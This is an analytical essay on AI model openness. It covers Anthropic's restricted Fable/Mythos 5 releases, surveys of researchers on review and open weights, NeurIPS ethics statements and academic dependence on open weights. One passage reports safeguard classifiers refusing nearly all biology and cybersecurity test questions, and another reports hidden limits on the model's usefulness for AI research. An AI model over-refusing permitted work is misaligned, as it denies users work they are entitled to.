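| 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts foreigners' access, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access after the government lifts the controls |
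| 6 October | It lets security professionals apply for three levels of access, including to Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic's statement of 2 June is the hardest to reconcile with what followed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the necessary safeguards. A week later, Anthropic was confident enough to release Fable 5. It has since said that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so that work must have been well advanced by 2 June.

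One possible explanation is that Anthropic lowered its standard for precision. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones in Fable 5 were strong and imprecise, and Anthropic deliberately let them block many harmless requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each request, and the older Opus 4.8 usually answered the ones they blocked. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from Andrew Ng's company, reports that the testing firm Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

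Marcus's comparison with GPT-2 is therefore only partly right. OpenAI eventually published the full weights it had withheld. Anthropic gave the public a model of similar general ability through a controlled interface and blocked the skill it had warned about. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) made this distinction in its title. Anthropic released later public versions, up to Fable 5.2, but the October programme still reserved the advanced hacking abilities for people who qualified. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic each withheld new attacks on cryptography, so by then at least one rival was also making discoveries it thought too dangerous to publish.

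### Evidence of truth and evidence of motive

Martin told Scientific American that predicting calamity rarely hurts an organisation's business. If so, a warning alone is weak evidence that the organisation is sincere. *Against credulous AI hype* goes further and argues that people should read the documents accompanying new models as advertising, though it accepts that not everything in them is false. A company may publicise a real danger because doing so is good for business.

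Repairs to the software, tests by outsiders and measured false alarm rates are evidence about whether a model is dangerous, and they would be equally good evidence if Anthropic cared only about its share price. OpenAI's staff seem to have been sincerely alarmed by GPT-2, but no one could later find any harm it had done. Anthropic's warning has more evidence behind it, but that doesn't mean its motives are better than OpenAI's.

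Choices that cost Anthropic money would be better evidence of its motives. The loss of nearly three weeks' sales in June does not count, because Anthropic did not choose it and probably did not expect it. Clark and the Amodeis supported withholding models at two companies, but both companies could profit from the publicity, so their support fits a favourite sales technique as well as it fits a lasting belief.

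A less flattering case came to light the day after Fable 5's release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and abandoned the policy after researchers accused it of sabotage. A hidden limit cannot have been meant as advertising. Anthropic may have been worried about AI speeding up its own development, but the limit would also have hindered competitors, and customers who didn't know about it could not judge the motive.

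Independent access would provide better evidence on both questions. A company that wanted only publicity would have little reason to let sceptics test its model and publish whatever they found. Anthropic gave the UK institute early access, which OpenAI's critics would have welcomed in 2019. But outsiders could not independently test Mythos 5, and the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version, prevented them from measuring it fully. Anthropic could have invited Khlaaf or Schneier to count the false alarms in a sample of unfiltered reports without giving them the weights.

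## What surveys of researchers show

The researchers who mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 were prominent but few. In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, Baobao Zhang of Cornell University and five colleagues asked hundreds of machine learning researchers about sharing and reviewing their work. Most favoured some review before publication, and only a minority thought researchers must always share their trained models.

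### A majority for review in 2019

Zhang's team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two largest general conferences. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 524 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey between 16 September and 13 October.

Of the respondents, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise pre-publication review of work with some chance of harmful effects. Support was higher among people who knew about AI safety research or wanted the field to give it more priority. Because such review involves discussing a paper without the power to block it, a researcher could support it and still expect almost everything to be published eventually.

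The team also asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of a project, showing each respondent three at random. The six answers ran from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". For a high-level description of the methods, 84% chose the strictest answer. Only 22% chose it for the trained model, the lowest figure of the seven. On average, respondents wanted the field to encourage sharing code, training data and models, but not to require it.

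Respondents outside the 22% did not necessarily want to keep models private. The next answer on the scale, that researchers need "a very strong reason not to share", is still a firm commitment to openness. The question also did not mention danger, so respondents may have been thinking of patients' privacy or trade secrets.

Even so, the answers suggest that the field was not united against limits. Many respondents apparently thought that researchers should normally share their work but should stop to discuss it when it might do harm. Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, respondents rated it among the more trustworthy technology companies, so the accusation that it was only seeking publicity had evidently not destroyed its reputation among researchers. They rated Facebook as the least trustworthy American technology company, and gave their highest ratings to scientific associations and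 international research organisations such as CERN. Respondents who worked in the United States gave its military 0.73 out of 3 for trustworthiness, so they might accept review by their own professional bodies more readily than review of the kind the NSA once wanted.

The majority for review is less secure than it looks, because most people did not reply. If 48% of them would have supported review, support among everyone the team contacted would have been

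0.17 × 59% + 0.83 × 48% ≈ 50%.

A difference of eleven points between respondents and non-respondents would have been enough to remove the majority. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to a later survey of AI authors. She suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Zhang's respondents did have weaker citation records than non-respondents, and more of them worked at universities. The team saw no worrying bias overall, but it could compare only facts such as gender and employer. It could not know whether people who cared about ethics were more willing to complete a 17-minute survey.

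The surveyors had leanings too. Three of the six worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as Shevlane did, and the Open Philanthropy Project paid for part of the research. The surveyors registered their analysis in advance, which made it harder to report only the results they liked.

### Academics and company researchers

Zhang's team found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers in their views on sharing, but the survey was poorly suited to finding one. The result therefore seems to be only weak evidence that researchers support openness on principle rather than out of self-interest, which should lead groups with different stakes to disagree.

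One reason is its size. Since each person rated three of the seven parts, only about 225 people rated trained models. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of them were academics and 75 worked in industry. With 22% choosing the strictest answer, the standard error of the difference between the groups (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/150 + 1/75)) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points.

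By the usual standard, a difference is significant only if it is about twice as large as this. If the true difference were ten points, a survey of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The team's own comparison may have been more sensitive because it used the whole six-point scale. But the team also replaced "don't know" answers with the overall average, which makes any two groups look slightly more alike.

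The categories were also crude. "Industry" covers employees of a chip maker, which gains when others publish models, and employees of a company that wants to sell access to its own. Because their interests differ, their answers could cancel out in an average. "Academia" covers theorists who never download models and students who depend on them. A professor with a second job at a technology company belongs in both categories.

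In 2019 companies had not yet built large businesses selling access to language models, so their researchers had less to lose from sharing weights than they would have today. Academics and company staff also earned citations in the same way. Two groups with the same interest would give the same answers even if every member thought only about their career.

The result is therefore modest evidence against a very large gap in views between university and company researchers in 2019, but it provides almost no evidence about whether self-interest shaped the views they shared.

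### What worried researchers in 2024

A much larger survey followed five years later. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reported the answers of 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv. The team, from University College London, invited 99,516 authors in June and July 2024. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey, and 4.3% gave answers that the team analysed.

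The team asked people what one thing about AI worried them most, and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. No single worry dominated, and the table lists those most relevant to openness.

| Main worry | Share of answers | How it bears on open release |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Favours limits, if a release adds to what attackers can already do |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% | Favours limits only if developers can prevent it by controlling access |
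| Misinformation | 8.8% | Was OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-2 |
| Hype | 5.1% | Encourages distrust of companies' claims, including their warnings |
| Regulation | 4.0% | Either way, since some feared too little and others too much |
| Concentrated power | 3.9% | Favours openness, if outsiders can afford to use the models |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Favours limits on the most capable models |

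Malicious use, the basis of the main argument for limits, was therefore the most common greatest worry. Far fewer researchers named concentrated power, which a leading argument for openness relies on. But the question asked only for a single greatest worry, so it missed concerns that people ranked lower. When the team asked directly, a majority agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

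The same caution applies to the low share for existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues treated as a corrective to the AI safety field's attention to speculative dangers. Another 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and many others may have ranked such risks just below their first choice.

Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned malicious, careless or excessive use of AI. This resembles the view of Shevlane's interviewees who wanted to stop misuse at the point of use. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, likewise found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Yet two-thirds of respondents agreed that creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. In Zhang's survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten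 to resign if their organisation worked on lethal autonomous weapons. They might not do so in practice, but people who thought technology was neutral would have little reason to give that answer. Shevlane's interviewees who disclaimed responsibility may not have been typical.

*AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports a survey in which 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks than benefits. But four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Tech Brew noted that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Opinions may have changed a good deal since.

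This sample was large enough to reveal small differences between employers. People in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as self-interest would predict. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, against 4% of other respondents) and slightly more likely to name lost jobs (9% against 7%). Employees who wanted to play down whatever embarrassed their industry would be unlikely to give those answers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* also reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

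### Openness in peer review

Some of the best recent evidence about openness concerns peer review rather than dangerous models. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan et al., 2025) surveyed people involved in ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in August and September 2025. ICLR publishes every submission and its anonymous reviews, including those of rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors decide whether to make the reviews of their rejected papers public.

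Of the 2,385 people who finished the survey, 89% wanted conferences to publish at least the reviews of accepted papers, and 84% wanted to allow public comments at some stage. Far fewer, 27%, wanted conferences to publish all rejected manuscripts, which would make researchers' own failed work public.

Self-interest is an obvious explanation. Among authors, 28% said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected submissions. Their most common reason was that later reviewers would hold the earlier rejection against them, and some feared that rivals would take their ideas. The true share may be higher, because the team recruited through ICLR, which publishes rejected submissions. Respondents also saw a benefit to the field, though they were reluctant to accept the personal risks. Of the 648 who received a late question on the subject, 72% believed that publishing rejected papers under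 the authors' names could deter people from submitting AI-generated junk.

But a principled supporter of openness could give the same answers. Reviews are often wrong, and an unfair one would stay attached to a paper permanently, which some respondents thought would hurt junior researchers most. Rao and colleagues expected people who did not avoid fully open conferences to be much keener on those conferences' rules, but they were only slightly keener. About 33% of this group wanted conferences to publish all submissions, compared with 27% of all respondents. Respondents' fear for their own papers therefore cannot explain most of the opposition, although people who submit to ICLR may dislike the exposure but tolerate it.

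Support for full openness may also have declined. In a survey after ICLR's first year, 2013, about 80% of participants said they would recommend its open policies over closed ones. Between a quarter and two-fifths of participants in a 2025 survey preferred the fully open option, depending on what the conference would publish. But the earlier survey did not offer a compromise option, which many participants might have chosen.

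Researchers also favoured limits on the use of other people's work. In the University College London survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said that AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Only a quarter of all respondents would let companies use anything publicly available. Someone who says that science should be open may be thinking of papers, and not of rejected drafts, training data or weights.

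### Surveys about open weights

No survey published between 2024 and 2026 seems to have had both a precise question about open weights and a sound sample of machine learning researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues came closest. They asked whether "advanced AI models should be open-source", and most respondents agreed. But the team deliberately left the disputed term "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have pictured only downloadable weights. "Advanced" could also mean the best model of 2024 or something far more dangerous. The article does not compare academics' answers to this question with those of company researchers, though the sample could have revealed a difference of about four points.

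*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a 2025 YouCongress poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". It does not describe how the poll chose its experts. The poll's wording also assumes the danger and omits how much a model would add to what people can already do. Someone might vote against the ban because they think it is unenforceable. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is part of the longest-running series of surveys of AI researchers, but that series focuses on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how good or bad its effects will be.

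A better question would describe a particular decision. The *International AI Safety Report* noted a broad consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk, so the question should state that risk. For example:

*A laboratory has trained a language model. Independent tests show that it enables people without special training to carry out serious cyberattacks. [Free tools already enable them to do this. / No existing tool enables them to do this.] The laboratory cannot recall the weights once it has published them. What should it do?*

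Respondents could choose between publishing the weights now, publishing them after six months to give others time to prepare defences, giving them only to vetted researchers, offering controlled access, and releasing nothing. The surveyors would randomly vary which bracketed sentence each person saw, and would also vary whether the laboratory was the respondent's own or a rival's. People who oppose limits because they expect little added harm should accept them more often when no existing tool can do what the model does. Those protecting their own work should be stricter with the rival laboratory.

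The surveyors should then ask respondents whether their recent papers depended on open weights and how their employers make money, so that the analysis can group people by what they stand to lose rather than by type of employer.

Such a survey is feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups requires about 400 people in each. Testing whether respondents who need open weights favour their own laboratory by ten points more than other respondents do would take about 3,100 answers in all, fewer than O'Donovan and colleagues collected. Low response rates are a harder problem. The surveyors could offer payment to a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation and check whether their answers differ. Even honest answers would be given without the burden of an actual rule, such as a conference requirement that researchers describe the possible harms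 of their own papers.

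## What researchers did when conferences asked about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering good and bad consequences for society. It also recruited specialists to review papers that raised ethical concerns. Nearly all authors complied, but most wrote little, and a year later the organisers dropped the separate statement.

### The 2020 rule

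The idea came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues. They objected that computing researchers described the benefits of their work but not its possible harms, and suggested using peer review to change this. The organisers were also reacting to the 2019 conference, where, one of them told Shevlane, some papers had drawn ethical complaints only after publication. One of these papers presented a system that generated a picture of a speaker's face from a voice recording, and a critic called it transphobic.

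The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. A poor statement alone was not grounds for rejection. However, the call for papers, reproduced in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, allowed the organisers to reject work on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, an organiser said a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from the ethics specialists.

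*The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, quotes the organisers' account. Ordinary reviewers flagged papers, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed the 13 that also had strong technical reviews. The organisers rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. The conference accepted about 1,900 papers that year, roughly 475 for each one it rejected on ethical grounds.

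### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The team treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10%. This figure depended partly on judgement, because 74 of the short statements were ambiguous and the team counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The figure would be 7% if none of the 74 were counted and 11% if all were.

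Authors opted out of writing a statement for 25% of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers. The other three-quarters of theory papers included one, though many were allowed to omit it. This is better evidence that researchers were willing to reflect than the overall rate of 90%, since most other authors had to write a statement. But some theorists may have written one only to be safe with reviewers.

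Most statements were short, with a median length of 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

To compare how much authors said about benefits and harms, the team counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative". The average statement had 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones, and 80% of statements had at least one negative word. The team called this a crude measure. An author can write "negative" without naming a harm, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how many authors discussed harms.

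Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021), whose study Ashurst and colleagues summarised, read a sample of 300 statements and sorted them by theme. They examined whether authors described good or bad consequences, and how specific and certain they sounded. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and labour in 6%. Some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none. Ashurst and colleagues also found vague statements, including one whose authors conceded that their method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was.

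The word "surveillance" appeared only 79 times in the full collection, so at most about 4% of statements used it. Yet some of Shevlane's interviewees thought most AI research could help with surveillance. Authors may have used other words for it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many left out a use they knew about.

Researchers also spent little time on their broader impact statements. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed researchers about the new rule in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. The vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside for help.

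Ashurst and Shevlane's criticisms of the rule are more credible because both had helped write an unofficial guide to the statements, and so had some reason to want the rule to succeed.

### Objections and replies

One respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey called the statement "one more burden" on overworked researchers. Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." An hour or two is little compared with the months a paper can take, but it is still wasted if nobody uses the statement. As far as Shevlane knew, the conference held no sessions to debate particular statements. Supporters replied that writing one was useful in itself because it made researchers consider the effects of their work.

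Other respondents did not feel qualified to predict social effects. The organisers of the 2021 conference tried to help by recruiting 105 ethics reviewers from many disciplines to advise authors, but these specialists found the task hard too. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that two ethics reviewers of the same paper disagreed about whether there was any ethical issue in roughly a quarter of cases. It was therefore reasonable for researchers to doubt their own expertise, although a person can think usefully about harm without being able to predict it.

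Many researchers also argued that their work was too far from any application. Fewer than one in five papers at the 2019 conference were mainly about applications, and most of the others improved general methods. Backpropagation, a way of training neural networks introduced in a 1986 paper, now underlies every application of deep learning, and its inventors could hardly have listed them all. The organiser Shevlane interviewed accepted this argument for the most theoretical work. A defender of the rule conceded on Twitter that a single paper might be the wrong place to consider social effects, but feared that most researchers would never consider them unless some part of the scientific process required it.

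An author who cannot foresee the harms of a general method should find its benefits equally hard to foresee. Yet the synonym counts suggest that authors found benefits somewhat easier to write about, which is consistent with self-interest. A more innocent explanation is that funders often ask applicants about "broader impact" and expect them to describe benefits.

The last common objection was that ethics review would bring politics into peer review. *The Ethics Board* accepted that professional misconduct or biased data could justify rejection, but warned that reviewers might reject papers because they disliked the questions or the results. One reader asked whether the criteria were public. This was a fair concern, because in 2020 the organisers had deliberately kept their guidance vague, hoping that standards would emerge from experience.

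The 2021 record gives it some support. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and in 97% of these cases only one of a paper's reviewers did so. As an experiment, the conference sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about

23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers,

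so the flags were not random, but whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who happened to read it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them.

A researcher could make all four of these objections and still think that some models are too dangerous to release, so none of them is an argument for openness.

### Why authors chose safe topics

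"Khal", an academic who works on general training methods, told Shevlane that authors try above all not to annoy reviewers. Persuading a reviewer that a proof was correct was hard enough without also starting an argument about ethics, so authors kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Someone with a faster training method might write that it could reduce carbon emissions, without having worked out whether it would. Other interviewees expected company lawyers and publicity staff to check statements, because a journalist could easily turn an honest admission into a headline.

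Shevlane found an example at ICLR in 2022. A paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, warned that a future AI with general intelligence might escape human control. A reviewer complained that the warning lacked nuance and asked the researchers to address the implications of their own paper. They deleted the warning and wrote that they could not "foresee any negative social impact". The reviewer had a point, since the warning was about the whole field, but the revised statement gave readers less information about risk.

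Shevlane concluded that the rules gave authors an incentive to avoid controversial topics. His evidence came from interviews and his notes on 14 papers and their ethics reviews, so it shows how the incentive works but not how many authors responded to it. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper is a counterexample, because it discussed misuse at length and won a best paper award. But few papers are strong enough for their authors to feel secure discussing misuse, and OpenAI could assign people specifically to analyse risks.

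A bland statement is therefore poor evidence of what its author believed. Researchers had reason to write about energy use instead of surveillance, whether they were privately alarmed about surveillance or had never thought about it.

### How the rules changed

In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question on whether authors had discussed negative effects on society. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They aimed to place "minimal burden" on authors and told reviewers to reward candour about harms. But any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine, and authors could use the extra page for something else.

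By 2023 the question applied only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper" (*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, 2024). The table compares the first and current rules at the two largest general conferences.

| Conference | What authors must provide | When organisers may reject a paper on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | A separate statement, or a note that it does not apply | Whatever the paper's scientific quality |
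| NeurIPS 2021 | A checklist, on which "no" can be an acceptable answer | In extreme cases |
| ICML 2026 | A separate statement, though two ready-made sentences are often enough | In extreme cases |
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist | In rare cases of gross violation of its code of ethics |

ICML lets many authors copy a statement that their work may have many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". In its *Research Ethics*, ICML also accepts much of the argument from distance, since it does not require authors to fully address speculative risks from general-purpose methods. NeurIPS (2026) describes its ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive.

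Conferences on language processing have become stricter about authors' checklists. Since EMNLP 2025 they have published the checklists with accepted papers, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. But ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. A reviewer who follows this definition would not object to a risk that most researchers in the field already take.

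### Thinking about harm and having a paper refused

Khal objected to the review process, not to thinking about harm. Khal told Shevlane that research is not neutral towards its later uses, but did not want a paper's acceptance to depend on a reviewer's ethical opinions. The survey respondent who compared the statement to fiction seems to have rejected the exercise itself. Organisers could address Khal's objection by separating the discussion of harm from the decision to accept a paper, but this would not satisfy the survey respondent.

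NeurIPS moved some way towards that separation. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The organisers rejected one paper from the main programme on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. They accepted eight others on condition of changes, and all eight eventually appeared.

In one of these eight papers, researchers had identified chess players by their style of play, and the organisers worried that the method could identify people in other settings. The researchers added a section arguing that studying the method in a harmless setting would help people understand its dangers. Shevlane thought that they had invented this justification afterwards and that a change of wording had been enough to save the paper. But ethics reviewers sometimes asked for more, including further experiments or limits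 on releasing data and code. They also objected when researchers who had attacked a system in public use broke the rule of coordinated disclosure by not properly informing the organisation concerned before publication.

Researchers can still post a rejected paper on arXiv, where anyone can read it, but they lose the credit for a NeurIPS publication. Opposition to rejecting papers on ethical grounds is therefore easier to explain by concern for careers or fair reviewing than by a belief that knowledge should be free.

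The authors' conduct is consistent with the 2019 survey, in which 59% of respondents supported pre-publication review. Those respondents supported discussing work that might do harm, not rejecting it or requiring a statement from every author. But the brief statements suggest that much of this support was shallow, since few authors spent more than two hours on the question when it concerned their own work.

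It is harder to tell how authors would respond if review threatened a paper they cared about. All eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 were published, but their authors would have lost their place at the conference if they had refused to make the changes. ICML's current rule could provide better evidence of authors' willingness to reflect on harm than the compulsory statements of 2020 did. Many authors can now comply by copying two sentences, so those who write more mostly do so by choice. Counting them would be especially informative among authors whose methods have obvious harmful uses.

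## What academic researchers stand to lose

Most NeurIPS authors spent an hour or two writing about harm. A limit on releasing weights could end a line of research for some of them, because universities train few large models and rely on the ones that companies give away. Academics who depend on these models have a reason to oppose limits, but they also know better than most people what would be lost.

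### The gap in computing power

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a tentative estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total includes chips that answer customers' questions as well as those used for research. University researchers have far less. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train and run models, for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting more. The sample was small and recruited informally. Even generous public provision is small compared with a leading company's computing power. Under a national programme, for example, Switzerland's universities were due to share 10,000 H100s, about 1/170 of OpenAI's estimated total.

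Epoch AI also reported that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and one from a university working without a company.

Academics cannot easily replace downloaded models with their own. Khandelwal and colleagues worked out that four A100 chips, an older type than the H100, could train a language model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, about the size of the smallest LLaMA, would take 170 days.

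Public computing centres help some academic researchers more than others. Allen and Taufer (2026) reported in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that a pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. From 2014 to 2023, however, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the country's shared academic systems. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version of the programme, but how that version will work is not yet settled.

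Academics can do influential work with few chips. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied papers from three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the best-equipped fifth had at least 84% of the computing power but no more than 32% of the citations. The finding does not show how academics would fare without open weights, because many groups with few chips relied on downloaded models that someone else had paid to train.

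### How many papers use open-weight models

The broadest recent count is in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which used software to find 157,446 papers across all the sciences that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, usually as a tool, from papers that used several, often to compare them. The table shows the share of each group that used particular families in the first half of 2026.

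| Model family | Developer | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | OpenAI, United States | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta, United States | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral | Mistral, France | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Any open-weight family | | 44.0% | 87.2% |

About 72% of the 2026 papers used at least one open-weight model family. Company researchers wrote some of these papers, so the figure measures how much science as a whole relies on open weights.

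Many of these models are now Chinese. Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025. American academics use them too. WIRED analyzed more than 5,000 NeurIPS papers and found that over 60 papers by American authors used Qwen, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). A rule that bound only American companies would therefore leave academics with many of the models they use today.

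Using an open-weight model is weak evidence that a researcher believes in openness. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions that used a single model family used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of such papers with no visible link to China. But the papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use other open models (15.0% against 18.5%). If researchers at these institutions had chosen Chinese models such as Qwen because they were open, one would expect them to favour Llama and Mistral too. Price, performance in Chinese and local support are more likely reasons, though Dunivin could not identify anyone's motives.

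Scientists also depend mostly on models that few people want to restrict. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined AI models of all kinds, including those that analyse images, and found that 78% of the models scientists had adopted since 2019 were open. Nearly three-quarters of those adopted in 2024 had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and in every field scientists tended to use models at least three years old. Most scientists would therefore lose little at first from a limit that covered only the most capable new models. They would lose more later, unless developers released the weights once the models were no longer unusually dangerous.

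Many academics could not run the largest models even if the weights were released. A model with a trillion parameters, about the largest size that developers have reported, needs 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight. Even at 4 bits per weight it would need 500 gigabytes, and four A100 chips hold only 320.

### What research needs the weights

A language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results, called activations, differ for every sentence. To learn how a model works, researchers record its activations, look for patterns that correspond to an idea such as a person's name, and then change those activations to see whether the output changes. The last step shows whether the pattern helps cause the model's behaviour or merely accompanies it. Researchers cannot do any of this through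 an ordinary commercial interface, which returns only the finished text. Among the academics whom Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed, 57% used their GPUs to analyse models.

Access to weights also helps researchers run experiments on training. A researcher can make two copies of a model, train them further on different data and compare the results. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, but decide which methods they can use and which measurements they can see. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists customised the model in 40% of cases where they adopted an open one, compared with 18% for closed ones. To find out how the original data shaped a model, however, researchers may also need that data and copies of the model saved partway through training. Few companies share these materials, and Stanford HAI found that the developers of only four of the 95 notable models of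 2025 had published their training code as open source.

Exact replication requires a model that does not change. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cited a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. Saving a copy of an open model's weights avoids this problem, although different hardware and software can still alter the results slightly. Partly for this reason, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advised social scientists to start with small, open models.

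A commercial product also contains more than a language model. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, and a researcher who sees only the final answer cannot tell which part produced it.

Michaelov and colleagues accepted that closed models are good enough for some research. One example can prove that a system can do something, including something harmful. If a model suggests a mathematical proof, people can check it without knowing how the model found it. Researchers who study how chatbots affect the public should usually study the products people use, most of which are closed.

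Michaelov and colleagues recommended open weights for most other research on models, and they wanted reviewers to be able to reject papers that used closed models without good justification. One of the ten researchers works at EleutherAI, which builds open models and would benefit from such a rule. But anyone with an account can check what a commercial interface returns, so readers do not have to rely on the team's impartiality.

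### One experiment with three kinds of access

Michaelov and colleagues described a test of whether a language model's predictions fit the physical world. In the example, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. "Leaves" is an unusual but workable ending, while "water" is impossible. The researcher wants to know how much more probability the model assigns to "leaves" than to "water".

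With the weights, the researcher runs the model once and reads off the probability it assigns to each word. If those probabilities were, for example, 0.002 for "leaves" and 0.00005 for "water", "leaves" would be 40 times as likely under the model.

With an ordinary interface, the researcher has to request the ending many times and count the answers. A thousand requests would produce "leaves" about twice and have a 95% chance of never producing "water". Getting ten instances of "water" would take about 200,000 requests, and hidden filters or settings could still distort the count. The researcher could ask the model which ending makes more sense, but that tests its ability to answer questions about sentences, which favours larger models with more training in answering questions.

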